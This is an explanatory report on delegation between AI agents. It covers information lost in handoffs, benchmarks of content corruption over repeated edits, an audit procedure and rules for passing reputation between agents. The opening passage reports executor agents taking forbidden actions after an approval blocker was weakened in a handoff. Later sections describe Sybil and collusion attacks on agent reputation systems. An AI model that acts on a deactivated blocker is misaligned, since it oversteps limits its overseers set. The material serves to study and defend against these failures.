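Another remedy is to leave the handoff alone and tell the executor to check for authorisation before acting. A mild version of this prompt cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent, and a strict version cut them to zero. But 95.3 per cent of the handoffs still contained a deactivated blocker. If A files one of these handoffs and an agent without the prompt picks it up next month, that agent could take the forbidden action. Someone who judges the chain only by its final action would not see this problem. It makes sense to use both remedies, with the prompt as a backstop for whatever the repair misses.

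### What a single agent would have got right

Neither experiment tested whether delegation made the outcome worse than if one agent had done all the work. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested this for web searches in *Lost in Delegation*. They asked agents for lists of independent facts, such as the release years of five books or the growth rates of four economies. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, an orchestrator (an agent that splits up a task and hands out the pieces) had to delegate each item to an executor running on the same model. The executor returned only its final answer.

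For facts from before the models' training data ended, both arrangements averaged 77 per cent accuracy. For more recent facts, the single agent scored 75 per cent and the delegating pair 66 per cent. An orchestrator that could choose between delegating and answering from memory scored 64 per cent. Across 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, compulsory delegation did worse in 21 and better in 10. With compulsory delegation, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates fell from 89 to 35 per cent, whereas a small Qwen model usually improved. All four models date from 2025, and each chain had only one hop between agents.

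Some of the loss happened when orchestrators passed on a request and added details that the user had never supplied. In one case, the user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its executor about a Lord Huron song of the same name, and the executor gave the song's correct release year, 2015. When GPT-5 had to delegate, its guess at whether a title was a book, a film or a song was right 93 per cent of the time for older books and 6 per cent for recent ones. The orchestrator could add reliable context only about things it already knew, and it had the least need to delegate questions about those.

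Other information never reached the orchestrator. When a website refused access, the single agent saw the error and could look elsewhere, and it still answered 73 per cent of the affected items correctly. With compulsory delegation, only 54 per cent were answered correctly. An executor often didn't mention that the page had failed, so the orchestrator might send another executor to the same page. These figures don't prove that the missing reports caused the gap, because the failed visits may have involved harder items in one set-up than in the other. Instructing executors to report such failures brought only limited gains.

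A handoff can lose even short strings. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models had to build working agents for business tasks. In one set-up, an orchestrator passed written instructions to a coding agent that saw nothing else, and about 10 per cent of builds lost the exact names of input and output fields. The strongest models did not have this problem, which suggests some handoff losses will shrink as models improve.

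### Damage over many rounds

Tests with ten or more rounds come closer to showing how losses build up, although they mostly use one model repeatedly instead of passing work between different agents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced the largest, DELEGATE-52, which uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. A model carries out an edit, such as splitting a ledger into one file per type of expense, and then reverses it in a fresh session by merging the files. A perfect model would recover the original document. After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, a program written for each field measures how much of the content is still correct.

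The last column in this table is a calculation rather than a result. It gives the score each model would have reached if every round trip had removed the same share of the remaining content as the first did.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
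| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

The 19 models tested lost about half the content on average. Every model in the table would have lost even more if it had kept losing content at the rate of its first round trip. One reason they didn't may be that most documents had fewer than ten possible edits, so models repeated some of them. Another may be that a passage that is already wrong can't become wrong again. The first round trip also didn't predict how far apart models would finish. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after it but ended almost 16 points apart.

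Average loss per hop makes the decline look smoother than it was and describes hardly any of the actual steps. In a typical run, a model completed several round trips almost perfectly and then lost a great deal in one. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least ten points a critical failure, and such drops account for more than 80 per cent of the total loss for every model. By the end, 38 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 55 per cent of GPT-5.4's had included at least one.

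Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it, and a buyer is more likely to notice a missing clause than a changed date. When four GPT models were given basic tools for editing files and running code, their final scores were six points lower on average than without the tools.

DELEGATE-52 does not test what Sun and colleagues studied, because every session received the whole document and a clear instruction instead of another agent's summary. Its results also become outdated quickly. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so newer models may well do better than any in the table.

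Earlier research used the children's game of telephone as its model. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts out of English and back again up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, the text said that a bus had been fined, and after 100, that a small car was getting compensation because a rock had hit it. Translation through French caused much less distortion.

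In that study, when several models translated through both French and Thai, nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds. Only 6 to 8 per cent of the statements still agreed with the original by then, and 4 per cent after 100 rounds. With the models' randomness turned down almost to zero, a translation chain through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised. Stricter instructions also reduced the loss.

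Results like these may depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that use language models to simulate societies, reports that effects such as telephone-game decay often vanish or reverse under a stricter design. One of its objections is that researchers tell models only to paraphrase a message, without any lasting memory of what they have read. That is a serious flaw in a simulation of human gossip, but it matters less for a delegation chain, where software often has one agent rewrite another's text with no memory of earlier stages. Still, the audit is a good reason not to treat the old telephone-game figures as a general law about language models.

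### Structured handovers in hospitals

Hospitals face a similar problem whenever doctors change shifts. The best-known remedy is I-PASS, which Starmer, Spector and colleagues evaluated in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2014). Doctors in training at nine hospitals learned to hand over every patient in the same order: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and a synthesis in which the receiver repeats the main points back.

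Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The rate of unpreventable injuries hardly changed, so an easier mix of patients is a less likely explanation. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after. However, the study compared two periods at the same hospitals, without a separate control group, and three of the nine hospitals showed no significant fall in errors. The programme also included training and observation by senior doctors, so the improvement can't all be credited to the fixed format.

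Like the repaired handoffs of Sun and colleagues, I-PASS handoffs state what the next person must do and what to do if the plan fails. Unlike them, I-PASS also asks the receiver to repeat the information back. That step needs adapting for AI agents, because the executor in the vendor example had acknowledged the missing approval and still asked to send the document. Asking an agent what it will do next is a better test than asking what it has read.

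### Auditing a handoff

These findings suggest a way to audit a handoff, although none of the studies tested the whole procedure. The audit starts with a list of fields that must be passed on word for word. The rest of the handoff can be a summary.

| Field | Example from the contract review | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The originator's request | "List the obligations in the supply contract, including amendment 2" | An agent works on the wrong item |
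| Instruction to stop | "Do not send the review to the supplier" | A condition becomes a caveat |
| Missing prerequisite and who can supply it | "Annex B needs approval from the head of legal" | The duty falls to nobody |
| Permitted fallback | "Request approval and wait" | The agent sees no alternative to going ahead |
| Figures, with units and source | "Liability cap: €1.2 million, clause 14.2" | A ratio or a phrase hides an error |
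| Exact names and versions | "Annex B, version 3" | An agent uses a superseded document |
| Failures and gaps | "Could not open schedule 4" | The next agent assumes that the search was complete |

The safest way to preserve these fields is to have ordinary software copy them from one handoff to the next, so that no model rewrites them. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, passing on the whole blocker directly preserved it every time, and even compression within a fixed format produced no forbidden actions. An auditor can then test the chain as follows.

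1. Prepare test tasks with known values in every field, and choose values that an agent couldn't guess. Include several prohibitions, because an agent that follows its other instructions may still ignore them. In a test of long conversations by Gamage (2026), *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, one model always included a required reference number, while its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73 to 33 per cent.

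2. Run the chain, save every handoff, and have a program search each one for the exact text of the fields. Record the results separately for each field and each hop, since an average could hide the one agent that turns figures into prose. The search will also flag harmless changes, such as "€1.2m" for "€1.2 million", but that is a small price for a test that doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

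3. Give a fresh agent only the handoff and a list of possible actions, and see which one it chooses. Then repeat the test with a handoff from an otherwise identical task in which legal has granted the approval. The agent should stop in one case and proceed in the other. An agent that always refuses would pass the test if the auditor used only the blocked version. Leave out any special prompt about authorisation at this stage, because it could produce a safe choice from a damaged handoff.

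4. Falsify a few figures in C's output and find the last handoff in which a checker with the contract can still spot each one. Note separately which figures have disappeared from the text, and whether a conclusion based on them remains. Include some errors of only a few per cent, since Singh and Pawar tested none that small.

5. Give the same tasks to a single agent with the same model and files, as a baseline for errors that don't come from the handoffs.

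A few clean runs prove little, because the worst losses in DELEGATE-52 were rare and large. Even if a field survives in each of 60 independent test handoffs, the true rate of loss could be nearly 5 per cent. The buyer may want several hundred tests for an instruction not to send something, and a new set whenever any provider changes its model.

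## Choosing a rule for passing reputation from agent to agent

The buyer may be unable to test C, because C belongs to another company and deals only with B. But suppose B has tested C on 18 contracts with known answers, and C got 16 right and 2 wrong. B can pass that record to A, and A can pass it to the buyer, who then needs a rule for how much it should still count.

Most designers agree that reputation should count for less once it passes from one agent to another. Song and Barber (2026) write in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* that trust passes across connections "albeit with some reduction". That phrase doesn't specify how large the reduction should be. The rules also differ in what remains once most of the trust has gone.

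To compare the rules, assume that each party has the same record with the next, 16 good results and 2 bad. B's opinion of C is functional trust. The buyer's opinion of A and A's opinion of B must be referral trust, so the 18 results behind each are past recommendations that turned out well or badly. Each of the three opinions is a link.

### Decay towards distrust or towards ignorance

A simple score for a record of 16 successes in 18 attempts is (16 + 1) / (18 + 2), or 0.85. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure stops a short record from producing a perfect score.

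The simplest rule multiplies the score by a fixed factor each time an agent passes it on. With a factor of 0.9, B's score of 0.85 for C becomes 0.77 when it reaches A and 0.69 when it reaches the buyer. The rule reduces C's score by the same proportion whether the recommender is careful or careless.

Multiplying scores avoids this by using each recommender's own score as the factor. A's score for C is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, and the buyer's is 0.61. The product rule for task success uses the same arithmetic, but there every agent had to do its own work correctly, whereas here A and B only recommend. Multiplying assumes that the recommended agent fails whenever the recommendation is unreliable, but a poor judge of contract readers will sometimes pick a good one by luck.

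Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, separates evidence against an agent from a lack of evidence. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. For *p* good results and *n* bad ones, *b* = p/(p + n + 2), *d* = n/(p + n + 2) and *u* = 2/(p + n + 2). The record of 16 and 2 gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). To turn an opinion into a single expected value, the user picks a base rate *a*, the score for an agent with no record, and calculates *b* + *au*. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected value is again 0.85.

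When A hears B's opinion of C, A multiplies B's belief and disbelief in C by its own belief in B as a recommender. The rest becomes uncertainty.

- B's opinion of C is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with an expected value of 0.85.
- A's opinion of C is (0.64, 0.08, 0.28), with an expected value of 0.78.
- The buyer's opinion of C is (0.512, 0.064, 0.424), with an expected value of 0.724.

Disbelief in C falls along the chain from 0.1 to 0.064. The buyer has less information about C than B does, but no more reason to think C is bad. A's 0.78 can also be calculated as 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5, where A accepts B's score with weight 0.8 and falls back on the base rate with weight 0.2. Each further link shrinks the remaining distance to the base rate by a fifth, so the expected value is 0.55 after ten links, and a longer chain brings it closer to the value for an unknown agent. Multiplying scores in effect sets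 the base rate to zero, so the result is 0.20 after ten links, and a long enough chain implies that the agent will almost certainly fail.

Reporting ignorance is usually more honest, but the score then depends heavily on the base rate. If most agents on a market are poor and the buyer sets the base rate at 0.1, the score for C after three links falls to 0.55. At a base rate of 0.9, C scores 0.89 with B and slightly more with the buyer, so C looks better to the buyer, who knows less about it.

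Subjective logic also treats a distrusted recommender like an unknown one. If A knows that B lies, A ignores B's praise of C rather than counting it against C.

### What happens to the evidence

Subjective logic has a less obvious problem with large records. Suppose B has tested C on 1,800 contracts instead of 18, with the same proportion of failures. A's opinion of C ought to become much firmer. But because A's belief in B is 0.8, A's opinion of C always has an uncertainty of at least 0.2, equivalent to a record of at most eight results. For A, B's 18 tests count as about five, and 1,800 count as about eight.

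Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone make this their main objection in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014). They illustrate it with a network of seven users in which only the last has first-hand evidence. When that user's negative results rose from 90 to 900, the negative evidence that reached the first user under subjective logic rose from 0.28 to 0.32 of a result. The objection holds even though their formula gives a limit four times too low in the case they work out, because of an error in converting uncertainty into evidence.

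The way B divides its reports matters too. In another of their examples, Bob runs experiments on Monday and Tuesday and tells Alice about them. Her uncertainty is 0.345 if she discounts each day's opinion and then combines the two, but 0.449 if Bob combines them first and she discounts the result. The evidence is the same in both cases, so B could make C look better documented just by reporting in smaller batches.

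Subjective logic's remedy is to count each link only once. When agents recommend each other along crossing routes, this can require discarding some links.

Škorić and colleagues propose Evidence-Based Subjective Logic, which discounts the evidence instead of the opinion. A accepts a fraction of B's results, and the fraction depends on A's opinion of B. If the fraction equals A's belief in B, A credits C with 12.8 good results and 1.6 bad ones. If the buyer then discounts A's report in the same way, 10.24 and 1.28 remain, and the expected value is 0.83, compared with 0.72 under ordinary subjective logic. The order and grouping of reports from one recommender no longer matter, and the method can handle loops. On data from a file-sharing network, it reached stable scores after 47 rounds of calculation, while a simple version using the old rule hadn't done so after 1,000.

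That shows the method is practical, but not that its scores are right. Škorić and colleagues say there is no "ground truth" to compare them with. They also leave open what fraction of the evidence to accept. When they try the square root of the belief, the buyer keeps 80 per cent of B's evidence instead of 64.

The new rule is also easier to exploit. Suppose A has a very low opinion of an agent M, with a belief of 0.1, and M claims to have seen C succeed 10,000 times. Under the new rule, A accepts a tenth of that, or 1,000 successes, and gives C an expected value of 0.999. Under ordinary subjective logic, the expected value is 0.55. The limit that Škorić and colleagues criticise therefore protects A from exaggerated claims, although it also discards good evidence from honest recommenders. They acknowledge the danger of opinions close to full belief. A delegator that adopts their rule should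 accept large counts only if it can check them.

In *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) modify subjective logic so that some good and bad evidence turns into uncertain evidence each time somebody passes an opinion on. In ordinary subjective logic, the amount of uncertain evidence is always 2, however far the opinion has travelled. Liu and colleagues concede that how trust propagates "is not well understood", although researchers widely rely on it, and they base their rule partly on commonly accepted assumptions.

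### The objection to any repeated formula

All these rules assume that A receives B's real opinion of C. Bergstra and Burgess (2006) object to this in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*. They define trust as one agent's expectation that another will keep a particular promise, and reputation as a valuation that one agent communicates to another. If B tells A that C deserves 0.85, A has only the number B chose to send. B may have rounded it up or may be repeating something it heard elsewhere.

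Bergstra and Burgess therefore call it "presumptuous" to say that A's trust in C equals A's trust in B multiplied by B's trust in C, because A doesn't know B's trust in C. A can choose to multiply by the number B reported, but that is A's policy, and no other agent has to adopt it. Bergstra and Burgess conclude that trust and reputation do not spread "in a faithfully recursive manner". Nobody can work out the buyer's trust in C by applying one formula link after link unless every agent uses that formula and reports truthfully.

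Their second objection, that promises aren't transitive, holds even if everyone is honest. C has promised B to resolve cross-references, and B has promised A a list of obligations, but C has promised the buyer nothing. B's record shows how C behaves towards B. If B is C's largest customer, C may do careful work for B and much worse work for a stranger who has B's recommendation.

A formula can still give a rough estimate, but both arguments rule out treating the buyer's 0.724 as the chance that C will be right. They also favour short routes. Bergstra and Burgess suggest that whoever holds an opinion send it directly to everyone who needs it, although they note that this leads either to a central authority or to a network in which everyone talks to everyone. In the contract review, B could send its signed test record straight to the buyer so that A's carelessness could no longer distort it,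 though the buyer would still depend on B's honesty.

### Rules without gradual decay

One rule, the trust ceiling, caps a delegatee's score at its delegator's score, so trust doesn't automatically fall at each link. If every agent scores 0.85, the last agent still has 0.85 after ten hops. But if A scores 0.85, B scores 0.6 and C scores 0.95, C's score in the chain from A to B to C is 0.6. The ceiling stops an agent from gaining more freedom by handing work to an accomplice with a higher score. However, it often underestimates ability, because people delegate to specialists when the specialists are better than they are.

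Network flow gives the same answer for a single chain. It treats each score as the capacity of a pipe, and the trust that reaches C is the largest possible flow, so the narrowest pipe sets the limit. The answer differs when there are several routes, because flow assumes that trust from different routes adds up. If C is also reachable through a separate chain with a capacity of 0.4, the total is 1.25, which cannot be a probability. Adding is reasonable only if the routes are independent.

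A hard limit on hops accepts any chain up to a certain length and rejects anything longer. Using one means assuming that distance doesn't matter until a chain passes the limit.

The following table gives the score for C when every link has the same record of 16 good results and 2 bad.

| Rule | 1 link (B) | 2 links (A) | 3 links (buyer) | 10 links | Value approached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor of 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0 |
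| Multiplying scores | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Subjective logic, base rate 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.55 | The base rate |
| Evidence-based version, base rate 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | The base rate |
| Trust ceiling, or flow along one chain | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | The lowest score in the chain |
| Limit of five hops | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | None |

### Scores that depend on the whole network

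EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives each agent one shared score, which all agents use. Each agent counts its good experiences with every other agent, subtracts the bad ones, replaces negative totals with zero, and divides so that the scores it gives add up to 1. An agent's shared score is the sum of the scores that others give it, weighted by their shared scores. Because the shared scores depend on one another, the calculation starts with a guess and repeats until they stop changing.

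EigenTrust scores agents in much the same way that Google's PageRank scores web pages. Both use an update of the form *r* = α*M*ᵀ*r* + (1 − α)*v*, where *r* is the list of scores, *M* holds the scores agents give each other, and *v* is a fixed starting distribution. The damping factor α, commonly 0.85, controls how much of an agent's score comes from other agents. At 0.85, an endorsement loses 15 per cent of its weight at each link, and a lower α moves the scores closer to *v*. In EigenTrust, *v* gives weight only to a few agents that the operator trusts from the start.

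These scores are shares of a total, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent is right. Suppose all of *v* goes to the buyer, each party endorses only the next, and C, who endorses nobody, returns its share to the buyer. The buyer then has 31 per cent, A has 27, B has 23 and C has 19. If A splits its endorsement equally between B and a new agent, C falls to 11 per cent, although C hasn't done anything differently.

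Dividing the scores also hides quality. An agent that has dealt only with B gives B its whole endorsement, whether B succeeded 16 times or once. The method can't easily represent ignorance, either. Škorić and colleagues tested a related formula on a network where every existing link had 10,000 good results and no bad ones. The last agent scored 0.501 out of 1 because the formula counted missing links as neutral opinions.

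Such methods work well for ranking many agents, for example to decide which ten contract readers to examine more closely, but poorly for deciding whether to accept C's reading of clause 14 without checking.

### Fake identities and collusion

So far, every recommender has been a separate agent with its own experience. But on an open network, one person can register a thousand agents and have them praise each other, a tactic called a Sybil attack. Song and Barber list Sybil attacks, collusion and fake reviews as weaknesses of reputation-based models, including EigenTrust. A rule that works well among honest agents may be useless on a market where new identities cost almost nothing.

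Suppose M, in whom A has a belief of 0.1, creates 100 fake agents. M vouches for all of them, and they all report that C is excellent. If A discounts each report using subjective logic and adds them up, each fake contributes about 0.22 of a good result, and all 100 together raise C's expected value to 0.96. The requirement to count M's link only once prevents this by keeping C's expected value at 0.55 however many fakes M creates.

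Under damping, fakes have to share whatever endorsement reaches M, but they can amplify it by endorsing each other. If two agents endorse only each other and α is 0.85, any standing that one of them receives from outside grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6. Lowering α to 0.5 reduces the factor to 1.3, but an honest endorsement then keeps only 12.5 per cent of its weight after three links, instead of 61 per cent. The choice of *v*, which distributes the starting trust, matters even more. If every identity gets an equal share, 9,000 fakes alongside 1,000 real agents receive 90 per cent of the starting trust, whereas they receive none if it all goes to known agents.

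Network flow has the clearest guarantee. However many fakes M creates, all their trust has to pass through the links from real agents to M, so their combined flow can't exceed the capacity of those links. But this holds only if the operator calculates one flow for all agents together. If the operator calculates each agent's score separately, each fake's score can reach that full capacity. A trust ceiling has the same weakness, since a thousand fakes can each score as high as M.

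Agents can also exploit starting scores. If C's record were 2 good results and 16 bad, its expected value would be 0.15. C could raise that to the base rate of 0.5 by registering under a new name. Decay towards ignorance is fair to honest newcomers, but it also rewards agents for abandoning a bad record. An operator can lower the base rate or make new identities harder to obtain.

None of these rules can detect collusion between agents that have earned their reputations honestly. If B has a good record and takes money to recommend C, A sees only a recommendation from a reliable source.

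### Two designs from 2026

ERC-8107, a proposal in Ethereum's series of application standards, limits the number of hops. It defines a registry in which agents, identified by names on the Ethereum blockchain, publish signed endorsements of each other. An endorsement is either marginal or full. Someone who wants to admit an agent to a joint task names a gatekeeper, and the agent must present a chain of endorsements that starts with the gatekeeper and ends with itself. By default, the chain can have up to five links, each at least marginal, but the person setting the rule can choose a maximum of anywhere from one to ten links.

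Trust does not decay within the hop limit, so a chain of five marginal endorsements counts as much as a single one. Even a limit of five hops can let in more than 100,000 agents if every agent endorses ten others and none of these overlap.

ERC-8107 adapts the "web of trust" that users of the encryption software PGP rely on to vouch for each other's keys. PGP records separately whether a key belongs to its claimed owner and whether that owner is careful in vouching for others. ERC-8107 uses a single trust level for both. For an agent in the middle of the chain, the level means that its endorsements are reliable, and for the last agent it means that the agent itself is acceptable. Endorsers can limit an endorsement to one field, such as commerce, but a check uses the same field for the whole chain. They therefore can't record in the registry that B reads contracts well but chooses helpers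 badly.

Unlike PGP, the registry never adds up weak endorsements from several sources, so endorsements from a hundred fakes count for no more than one. Still, one careless endorsement of M is enough to let in every fake that M endorses, as long as the chain stays within the length limit. To limit this risk, the proposal lets a gatekeeper require that every chain pass through an "anchor", such as a known auditor, but the anchor doesn't have to endorse the last agent directly. With a limit of five hops, a chain can run from the gatekeeper to the auditor, to a careless client of the auditor, to M, and then to a fake. With a limit of two, the auditor must endorse the newcomer directly, which is much safer but admits far fewer agents.

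A gatekeeper can also refuse to rely on a particular agent. If Alice has denied Carol, a chain from Alice through Bob to Carol fails, even if Bob fully endorses Carol. This gives first-hand distrust priority over second-hand praise, unlike formulas that average everything together.

*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) extends PageRank to markets for software agents. Each agent has a list of numbers instead of a single score, so an agent can have a high reputation in law and a low one in medicine. When agent A calls agent B about a contract, A passes mainly its reputation in law to B. The damping factor is 0.85 by default.

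If A pays B for a task, that link also has three times the weight of an ordinary one, while a call whose content the system can't read has 0.3 times the weight. Seliuchenko writes that a chain of paid delegations amplifies trust in the final recipient, so C gains standing when A pays B and B pays C. Trust still fades with distance, because the damping applies to paid links too. If A and B each make one paid and one unpaid delegation on the same topic, C receives about 41 per cent of A's standing through two paid links, but less than 5 per cent through two unpaid ones. If A and B each delegate to only one agent, payment makes no difference, because the weights of each agent's links are scaled to add up to 1.

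Seliuchenko doesn't test this amplification separately. The signal may also be unreliable, because B pays C when the work arrives and may not notice an answer that is confident but wrong. C can therefore gain reputation from contracts it misread.

TrustFlow's attack tests used ten search queries and 50 agents, two of them malicious in most attacks. The tests measured the share of the top five results whose field matched the query. That share was 78 per cent without an attack, and no attack lowered it by more than four points (two of the 50 search results). But a malicious medical agent that reaches the top of a medical search counts as a correct result, so this measure could miss a successful attack. The ranking of two malicious agents that sent 148 spam calls is more reassuring, since they placed 39th and 42nd. Even so, this kind of attack can involve thousands of agents, so a test with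 two is very small.

### Setting the rate

Every rate in these rules is a design parameter, including the damping factor of 0.85, the limit of five hops, the triple weight for payment, the base rate of 0.5 and the fraction of evidence that a delegator accepts. The designers chose these values to make a calculation converge, limit attacks or keep chains short. They did not measure how much less reliable an agent is when a stranger recommends it than when a direct acquaintance does. Subjective logic takes its factors from records of recommendations, which is better, but the form of its rule is still an assumption.

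The buyer can test how much the choice matters by repeating the calculation with other reasonable base rates and formulas. Suppose the buyer will accept C's work unchecked only if C scores at least 0.75. From the same record, subjective logic gives C 0.72 with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.77 with a base rate of 0.6, while the evidence-based version gives 0.83. The buyer should therefore check the work under the first calculation but not under the other two. When the decision changes this easily, the buyer should ask B for the 18 contracts and C's answers to them, because choosing a formula can't settle whether C is good enough.

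## Testing whether inherited trust is deserved

Every formula for passing on reputation predicts that if A trusts B and B trusts C, A will come to trust C more than A would trust a stranger, and C will deserve that trust. Both predictions can be tested, but most studies have tested only the first, because websites where people rate one another have plenty of data on it.

### Predicting whom people trust

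Epinions, a product review site, let users mark one another as trusted or distrusted. Guha, Kumar and colleagues (2004), in *Propagation of Trust and Distrust*, used 841,372 of these ratings to test 81 combinations of prediction methods. They hid 3,250 ratings, one at a time, and tried to predict each from the others. The best combination was wrong 6.4 per cent of the time. This is less impressive given that 85 per cent of the ratings were positive, so always predicting trust would be wrong only 15 per cent of the time. On a smaller set with equal numbers of trusted and distrusted users, always predicting trust would be wrong half the time, and the best combination was wrong 14.7 per cent of the time.

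This is weaker evidence than it looks that trust is transitive, meaning that A's trust in B carries over to C, because a method that ignores transitivity did just as well. Suppose A and another user, D, both trust B, and D also trusts C. The method, called co-citation, ignores B's opinion of C and infers that A will trust C because A and D seem to have similar tastes. On the balanced set, co-citation was wrong 15.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.2 per cent for following trust from A to B to C. Guha and colleagues were surprised, because they had expected following trust to do best. Much of what looks like inherited trust may therefore come from like-minded people trusting the same users.

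How the program turned scores into yes-or-no answers also mattered a great deal. One rule counted a fixed share of the highest-scoring users as trusted. When the program followed only positive ratings, this rule did no better than guessing on the balanced set. Another rule, applied to the same scores, used A's existing ratings of people with scores similar to C's, and it cut the error to 17.5 per cent. An inherited score was much more useful to somebody who could compare it with their own experience, which a newcomer to a network of agents doesn't have.

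Distrust was useful too, provided it was passed on only one step. If A trusts B and B distrusts C, that should count against C. But when the program also drew conclusions from the opinions of people A distrusts, it sometimes did worse than always answering "trust". This supports ignoring a distrusted recommender, as subjective logic does, instead of believing the opposite of what they say.

The data give little guidance on how fast trust should fade, because very different rates of decay can fit the same ratings about equally well. Guha and colleagues tried keeping either half or nine tenths of the weight at each further step. With one-step distrust, the error rates for these two settings on the balanced set were never more than four points apart, and which was lower depended on the rule for turning scores into answers.

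Part of the reason is that most of the tested pairs were only two steps apart. Guha and colleagues varied the number of steps the program could take, which isn't the same as measuring accuracy at each distance. When the program followed only positive ratings, allowing four steps instead of one cut the error on the balanced set from 30.0 to 15.3 per cent but raised the error on the full set from 12.0 to 15.7 per cent. These figures imply that the program missed far fewer distrusted users but wrongly rejected about four times as many trusted ones.

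Jennifer Golbeck's 2005 dissertation, *Computing and Applying Trust in Web-based Social Networks*, examined how accuracy changes with distance. Her trust estimates got worse as the path between two people got longer, so her algorithm, TidalTrust, uses the shortest paths it can find. This is evidence that second-hand opinions lose value with distance, but not that they lose the same amount at every hop.

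Liu and colleagues later compared TidalTrust with their own modified subjective logic, using four-level trust ratings from Advogato, a site for software developers, and from the network in which PGP users certify one another's keys. They measured accuracy on 200 hidden ratings with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned ratings. Their method scored 0.70 on Advogato and 0.75 on PGP, compared with 0.617 and 0.605 for TidalTrust. They chose settings that worked well on these same networks, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated. They also don't separate the results by path length.

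Ordinary subjective logic did worst of the three. Its score on Advogato ranged from about 0.35 to 0.60 depending on the settings, while the modified version stayed between 0.60 and 0.70. However, Liu and colleagues had to adapt ordinary subjective logic to networks of this shape, which may partly explain its poor result.

They also tested EigenTrust, which gives each agent one shared score. Only about a fifth of its rankings on Advogato, and a tenth on PGP, were at least moderately close to an individual user's own ranking. This was expected, because a shared score can't reflect differences of opinion between users. It is still a reason for a delegator with unusual needs to be careful about choosing agents from a public ranking.

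Song and Barber describe several newer models, including TrustGNN, that learn from existing ratings how much weight to give different chains of trust, so nobody has to set a discount by hand. But these models still predict how one person will rate another. That is a serious limitation for the buyer, who needs to know whether C will read the annex correctly, because even a widely trusted agent can misread it.

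### Whether a good record reduces checking

To judge whether trust is deserved, an experimenter has to know how reliable the trusted party is. Chen (2026) ensured this in *Trust Between AI Agents* by scripting one of the players in a game. Four agents each hold one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when someone submits a password made of all four answers. Agents can see who has endorsed an answer to each puzzle, but not the answer itself.

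In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to check a puzzle, or submit a password. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it. If nobody submits one, the game eliminates an agent at random, so waiting is dangerous too. Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth is the scripted partner, which gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule.

Chen treats a fall in paid checks as a sign of trust. Chen measures the fall against the same model playing without memory of earlier games, so a model that rarely checks anyway doesn't count as trusting.

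| Checks per game | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four of the six models checked about 60 to 85 per cent less when the partner was always right. GPT-5.4 mini checked about 40 per cent less, but the paper is inconsistent about whether that fall was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed how often it checked. These results come from only five runs per model with a reliable partner and ten for each schedule of failures, so small differences between models mean little.

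The counts also cover checks on the whole team, which makes the results harder to interpret. Without memory, only 7 per cent of GPT-5.1's checks were on the scripted partner, or about 0.2 per game. Most of the drop in its checks must therefore have come from checking the other agents less, and those were copies of itself. The evidence is better for Opus, whose checks on the partner fell from roughly 1.2 to 0.2 per game.

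After a single wrong answer in the first game, most models checked more than they otherwise would have, even though the partner was right in the next ten games. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking as much as if it had no memory. Sonnet made practically the same number of checks with and without the failure, an exception Chen does not discuss. The models generally checked less as the partner kept answering correctly, but this recovery was slower than the original growth of trust and usually incomplete by the eleventh game.

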